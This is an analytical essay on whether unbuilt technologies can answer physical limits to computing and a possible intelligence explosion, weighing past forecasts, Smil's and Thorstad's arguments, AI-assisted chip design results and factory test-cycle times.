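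## Is it reasonable to answer with technologies nobody has invented yet?

It can be reasonable to answer a limit on today's chips with a technology that doesn't exist yet, depending on the technology and what the answer is meant to prove. Carbon nanotube processors already work in laboratories, while components smaller than atoms would need physics that nobody has discovered, yet people call both "future technology". A possible invention is enough to rebut the claim that progress must stop, but showing that progress will continue quickly takes much more evidence.

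### Four grades of unknown technology

| Grade | Example | What people know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated but not manufactured | A processor made of carbon nanotube transistors | The device works | Whether anyone can make billions of them without defects, and at what price |
| Allowed by known physics but unbuilt | A large reversible computer that uses less energy per operation than the Landauer limit | No known law forbids it | Whether the parts would work together at scale |
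| Suggested by an existing example | A machine that thinks as well as a person on 20 watts | Matter can do this | How to build one, and whether silicon would be suitable |
| Requiring new physics | Components smaller than atoms | Nothing that supports it | Whether it is possible at all |

A working device is the best evidence because it shows that the physics works, leaving questions of engineering and money. Those questions can take decades to answer, and they remain open for nanotube transistors, which were first made 28 years ago.

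For an unbuilt machine that known physics allows, the evidence is a calculation. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation is:

**speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)**

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen and oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to weigh e^(9.4/4.4), or 8.5 times, as much full as empty, which is difficult but possible. Gunpowder exhaust moves at about 1 kilometre per second, which gives a ratio of about 12,000. Engineers could therefore use the rocket equation to identify the right kind of fuel decades in advance, but not to predict when the engines would be ready or what they would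 cost.

A calculation also accounts only for the obstacles included in it. Markov described superconducting circuits, cooled to 4 kelvin, that released less heat than the Landauer limit. They apparently could not be scaled up, and he judged them no more practical than ordinary low-power chips with a refrigerator.

No calculation is needed to show that a brain is possible, since brains exist. But people had always known from birds that flight was possible, and this did not help anyone predict when the first aeroplane would fly. Nature also doesn't provide an example of everything that is possible. Polansky points out in *The limits of technological potential* that birds and fish hinted at flying machines and submarines, but nothing in nature hinted at radio communication or a flight past Pluto.

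There is no evidence for technologies that need new physics. Markov is right that discovering new particles could help engineers get round various limits on computing, but almost all the particles physicists have discovered since the 1930s decay within a tiny fraction of a second, so nobody could build a computer from them.

Most of the case for a singularity does not need new physics. A device that has already been demonstrated could get past the limits of silicon transistors if someone learned to manufacture it, and reversible computing could in principle get past the Landauer limit. However, Kurzweil's suggestion that intelligence might grow for ever by creating other universes does need new physics.

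### What happened to earlier limits

People who expect a replacement usually argue that engineers have got past every earlier limit. Markov's 2014 review can be used to partly test this argument, because it covers both limits that engineers got round and advances that did not arrive on time.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Light with a wavelength of 193 nm cannot print features smaller than about 69 nm | Chipmakers used it down to the "14 nm" generation |
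| Design methods work for blocks of up to 50,000 logic cells, but long wires prevent further growth (1999) | By 2010, better layout software had made the problem less important |
| Chips of the "45 nm" generation will run at 10 gigahertz | They ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz |
| Quantum computers will have 50 qubits, their basic units of information, by 2012 (2004) | IBM announced a 50-qubit machine in 2017 |

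In the first case, chipmakers got round the 69 nm limit without breaking the law of diffraction. The limit assumed a mask that looked like the finished pattern, and they used distorted masks instead. Markov draws the general lesson that getting round a limit starts with understanding what it assumes.

Nobody got round the limit on clock speed. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead, which helps a defender whose argument needs more computation, but not one whose argument needs each step of a calculation to go faster.

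Markov argued that the two forecasts were too optimistic because people assumed solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them, and overlooked important limits. Anyone who relies on future inventions risks the same mistake.

Many technologies have also failed to replace silicon chips or the methods for making them. IBM worked for more than a decade on computers with superconducting switches but gave up in 1983. The American engineer Seymour Cray built a supercomputer from gallium arsenide, a faster material than silicon, but his company delivered only one and went bankrupt in 1995. In the early 2000s, researchers used live viruses to arrange materials into tiny patterns. The viruses were more than 20 nm across, and ordinary printing with light soon produced finer patterns.

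A replacement for silicon has to do everything silicon does, and silicon keeps improving. Quantum dots, tiny specks of semiconductor, can switch a trillion times a second, but sending signals over a distance with them is hard. Markov concluded in 2014 that conventional chips, despite their slowdown, were still improving faster than the most promising alternatives.

### Remembering only the winners

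Kurzweil's list of five computing technologies contains four transitions, and all four succeeded. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating probabilities from a short record adds one success and one failure to the count. This gives the next transition a chance of success of (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 83 per cent.

That figure is too generous because Kurzweil made the list by starting from computers that worked and tracing their ancestors, so it includes only technologies that had succeeded. Superconducting switches and gallium arsenide do not appear. Choosing to study computing has the same problem, since people became interested in its history because it had gone so well.

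The same reasoning would have predicted that passenger travel would keep getting faster. Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, reports in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that intercontinental travellers moved at about 35 kilometres per hour on the ocean liners of 1900 and at 885 on the Boeing 707 of 1958. An observer in 1958 had seen aeroplanes replace ships and jets replace propellers, and could reasonably have expected supersonic airliners next. They did come, but Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and today's airliners are only a few per cent faster than the 707. Faster travel was physically possible, but it used too much fuel and made too much noise for most airlines to want it.

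Critics also remember the wrong predictions that Moore's law was about to end better than the accurate 2016 forecast that chip dimensions would level off around 2024. Epoch AI admits that it hand-picked its examples of successful foresight, including Tsiolkovsky's, and that a full list of such attempts might look much worse.

A defender who counts on future inventions also has to allow for new limits that future discoveries could reveal. Markov suggested that difficulties with emerging technologies may be signs of limits nobody has identified yet, and gave as a possible example the surprising difficulty of building large, reliable quantum computers.

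### An answer to every limit

Polansky's main objection is that an appeal to unknown discoveries can never fail. He describes two such arguments. One is that nobody in the past could have imagined electricity or nuclear power, so nobody today can imagine what future machines will do. The other is that science will discover new laws, which may permit what the present ones forbid. Anyone who accepts both arguments can no longer use existing knowledge to argue that anything is impossible.

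He adds that the comparison with the past is misleading. People in the 15th century did not know how big atoms were or that energy is conserved, so they had no good way to work out what technology could not do. People now know both. This argument is strong for the conservation of energy and the speed-of-light limit, which physicists have tested thoroughly, but weaker for particular devices, because the quantum theory that describes atoms also made the transistor possible.

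The objection works against someone who says only that a solution will be invented. They could say the same about the speed of light as easily as about the limits of silicon, so we learn nothing about either. But the objection fails if a defender names a device and a date. Kurzweil did both when he forecast three-dimensional circuits, so anyone can compare his forecast with progress so far. Polansky himself accepts that versions of the singularity that specify a date can turn out to be wrong.

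Defenders can reply that critics make forecasts too. Anyone who says that present limits will stop AI is predicting that nobody will find a way round them in time. Krauss, for example, forecast that a trillionfold gain in efficiency would take 120 years, but computers may have covered more than five of those twelve orders of magnitude in the first decade. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, and concern the technologies themselves only to a small extent. That describes the dispute over unknown inventions well, though parts of the wider argument can be settled by measurement, such as how much heat a chip gives off.

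The other reply is that a limit of one technology is not a law of nature. Markov reported that Moore's law had another 10 to 20 years left according to the semiconductor industry's roadmap, and 150 or 600 years according to two calculations from basic physics. These figures do not conflict, because the roadmap covered chips that companies knew how to develop, while the calculations covered any possible computer. It is therefore a mistake for critics to treat the roadmap as a law of nature, or for defenders to treat the physical ceiling as a production schedule.

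### Do other fields improve as chips did?

A full-stack explosion would need progress in power generation, mining, construction and transport as well as in computing. Smil argues that the history of chips has given people false expectations of the other fields. The doubling times below follow from his growth rates.

| What improved | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 46% | 1.5 years |
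| Light per watt from indoor lamps, 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Fuel economy of new American cars, 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| American corn yields since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
| Steel made per unit of energy, 1950–2010 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Efficiency of steam turbines, 20th century | 1.5% | 46 years |

If AI made research ten times as fast, and each field improved ten times as fast as a result, steel and turbines would double in efficiency about every four or five years. But some technologies can't double in efficiency even once more. Combined-cycle power stations, which use the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, already turn about 60 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so doubling their efficiency would take it above 100 per cent, which is impossible.

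Solar power, which an industrial explosion would probably rely on, is one of the faster-improving fields. Smil lists solar cells among the technologies that advances in electronics have transformed. His figures also measure how good each machine is, not how many people can build, and ten times as many turbines can generate ten times as much power even if turbines never improve.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked the same habit of extrapolation in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He described devices that send signals directly from the brain to a computer. They carried 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts expected them to match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann called this a fantasy, because users had to concentrate so hard on each signal that speaking was far easier.

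Later research has undermined Nordmann's example. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, between two-fifths and half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann was wrong about the obstacle, which researchers avoided by decoding the brain signals that people produce when they try to talk, although the enthusiasts were also wrong about the date and the speed.

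Nordmann's other example is better evidence against the idea that all fields advance together. A "lab on a chip" can take many measurements from one drop of blood, but the extra data will do little to improve diagnoses without great advances in pathology, physiology and the study of how the body's systems interact. He also noticed that experts tend to doubt extraordinary claims about their own field but accept them about others. Chip engineers worried that nanotechnology might not rescue Moore's law, while believers in the singularity assumed it would.

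### Who has to prove what?

The philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on defenders. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The hypothesis says that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.
2. Growth that fast rarely lasts, because ideas get harder to find, single bottlenecks hold up whole processes, and resources run short.
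3. So the hypothesis starts out improbable, and only strong evidence could make it credible.
4. Showing that such growth is physically possible is not strong evidence.
5. Defenders have offered little else, so people should give the hypothesis a low probability.

Thorstad accepts that people may find ways round some physical limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look. He does not claim that a singularity is physically impossible. His statement that transistors are about ten atoms across is true only of their thinnest layers, but his argument does not depend on it.

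The fourth step is correct when applied to anyone who predicts a singularity, but it does not support the claim that one cannot happen. The hypothesis's initial probability also depends on whether it requires several inventions together or just one of several. Suppose a singularity needs five independent advances, each with an 80 per cent chance of arriving in time. The chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If any one of five independent advances would be enough, and each has only a 20 per cent chance, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Replacing the silicon transistor is more like the second case, because there are several candidates and one would do. Speeding up an entire industrial economy is more like the first, because mines, power stations and chip factories all have to keep pace.

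Thorstad's best evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from chips. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry put far more people and money into research. Thorstad adds that AIs doing the research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the people working on it.

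Ideas can become much harder to find and still come fast enough for an intelligence explosion. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If AI did the research and nothing else held it up, progress would accelerate as long as this ratio stayed above one.

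More recent figures weaken the defenders' case. If research effort keeps growing at the same rate, it will double about 1.2 times by 2038. Under Imec's roadmap, logic density would double 1.7 times by then, or about 1.5 times for each doubling of effort. With shrinking alone, the ratio falls to between 0.7 and 1. These figures do not rule out a chip-technology explosion, because density is only one way to improve a chip. But they suggest that Thorstad's argument is much stronger for transistors now than it was for most of their history.

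### What AI has contributed so far

The reply to critics also depends on AI improving many fields at once. People have already used AI to work on chips, materials and data centres, which provides some evidence about this, but most of it comes from systems much weaker than the best models of 2026.

The best-known case is AlphaChip, a Google system that decides where to put the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory. It learns by trial and error, using a score as its reward. In 2021, Google researchers wrote in *Nature* that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human designers. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports the company's claims that AlphaChip saves thousands of hours of work on each generation of Google's AI chips and that Google has also used it for its Axion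 processors.

Outside researchers have not been able to confirm that AlphaChip is better than older methods. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) compared two independent evaluations and concluded that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly the good ones. Google objected that one of the evaluations used outdated chip technology and too little computing power, and did not pre-train AlphaChip on other chips first.

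The team behind that evaluation then repeated its tests with these objections in mind. In a revised version of their study, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used Google's own pre-trained model and trained it for twice the suggested number of rounds. The results for a small processor design that Google had published were:

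| Method | Estimated length of wire | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.94 metres | 55 hours | 8 GPUs and 576 processor threads |
| Human expert | 0.93 metres | not stated | none |
| Simulated annealing | 0.80 metres | 11 hours | 80 processor threads |
| Commercial software | 0.75 metres | about a minute | 16 processor threads |

AlphaChip beat the human expert and the commercial software on the score it was trained to improve, which combines wire length with measures of crowding. But Cheng and colleagues found that this score poorly predicted the quality of the finished chip. Its correlation with one of the main measures of timing was only 0.05. On three other test designs, the commercial software's layouts produced chips that used 1, 5 and 8 per cent less power than those with AlphaChip's layouts. Google has still not released all the data and code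 behind the 2021 paper, so AlphaChip may do better on the company's private designs. Its use in real products shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than the alternatives.

AlphaEvolve, a newer Google system, has produced clearer gains. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter the better ones, and scores the results with an automatic test that the user normally supplies. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, and that it removed unnecessary logic from an arithmetic circuit in one of the company's AI chips. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in training its Gemini models 23 per cent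 faster, which shortened the training by 1 per cent.

A gain of 0.7 per cent is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but doubling the company's computing power would take about 100 such gains. Ordinary mathematical methods have sometimes achieved more. Markov's 2014 review mentions an optimisation technique that saved 30 per cent of the power in some Intel chips.

AI can also design whole processors, though not yet leading ones. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described QiMeng, an AI system for designing chips. They compared the first processor it designed to Intel's 486, from 1989, and the second to a phone processor design from 2012. That is rapid progress, but such a tool would speed up the design of leading chips only if it also worked on much larger and newer designs.

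In materials science, AI has produced far more predictions than useful products. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Also in 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other scientists reanalysed the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, partly because its software had misidentified known compounds.

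Data-centre cooling has less room for improvement. In 2016, DeepMind reported that its AI had cut the energy Google used for cooling by 40 per cent, and all overheads, including electrical losses, by 15 per cent. In a typical data centre, where overheads add 30 per cent to the energy the computers use, cutting overheads by 15 per cent would reduce total energy use by about 3.5 per cent. Removing every overhead would reduce it by 23 per cent. When DeepMind and a cooling company tested a similar system on two commercial sites, it saved 9 and 13 per cent of the cooling energy.

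AI has therefore helped in several fields at once, as predicted in the reply, but the confirmed gains are small. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips rises by 30 to 40 per cent a year, mostly because of human engineers using conventional software. Newer AI systems may contribute much more, but nobody has independently measured a gain in chips, materials or cooling large enough to suggest an explosion.

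### Why laboratories and factories slow the loop

AlphaEvolve works best where a computer can test an idea accurately in seconds. AlphaChip shows what can go wrong when the score is only approximate. A new kind of transistor can be tested reliably only by making it.

A silicon wafer takes about three months to pass through a leading factory, and a standard reliability test runs the finished chips hot for 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Each round of making and testing therefore takes about four and a half months. Suppose engineers spend another four and a half months on analysis and redesign, and AI could do this part instantly.

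| Rounds needed | With human engineers | With instant AI design |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 5 | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |

If the number of rounds stays the same, unlimited intelligence only halves the time. The numbers are illustrative but roughly in line with experience, since about 12 years passed between the first research papers on FinFETs and their widespread use. AI could save more time by trying many versions in each round, or by simulating devices well enough to need fewer rounds. But simulation helps most when people already understand the physics, and a new material is likely to behave in ways the simulation leaves out. Factories also have limited room for experiments, because test wafers take up machines that could be making chips to sell.

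Epoch AI argues that forecasters have largely ignored this kind of question. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, as expecting superhuman AI to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates its own research. But Cotra's forecast also relies on the assumption, which hardly anyone has checked, that a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle to such technologies.

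The essay proposes checking such an answer in three steps: define one technology precisely, state what the AI can do and how many copies of it there are, and estimate how long they would need. It identifies only one public attempt. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that large numbers of robots could build, and calculated that its capacity could double in weeks. If that is right, power would not delay a full-stack explosion for long once the robots existed. Nobody has published a similar estimate for a replacement for silicon chips.

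Nobody knows how a superintelligence would think, but it would still be useful to estimate whether a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could develop a new chip technology within a few years. If they could, more intelligent systems could too. If they could not, the estimate would show which steps were holding them up. Greater intelligence might solve a shortage of good ideas, but each wafer would still take three months to make until someone built a faster factory.
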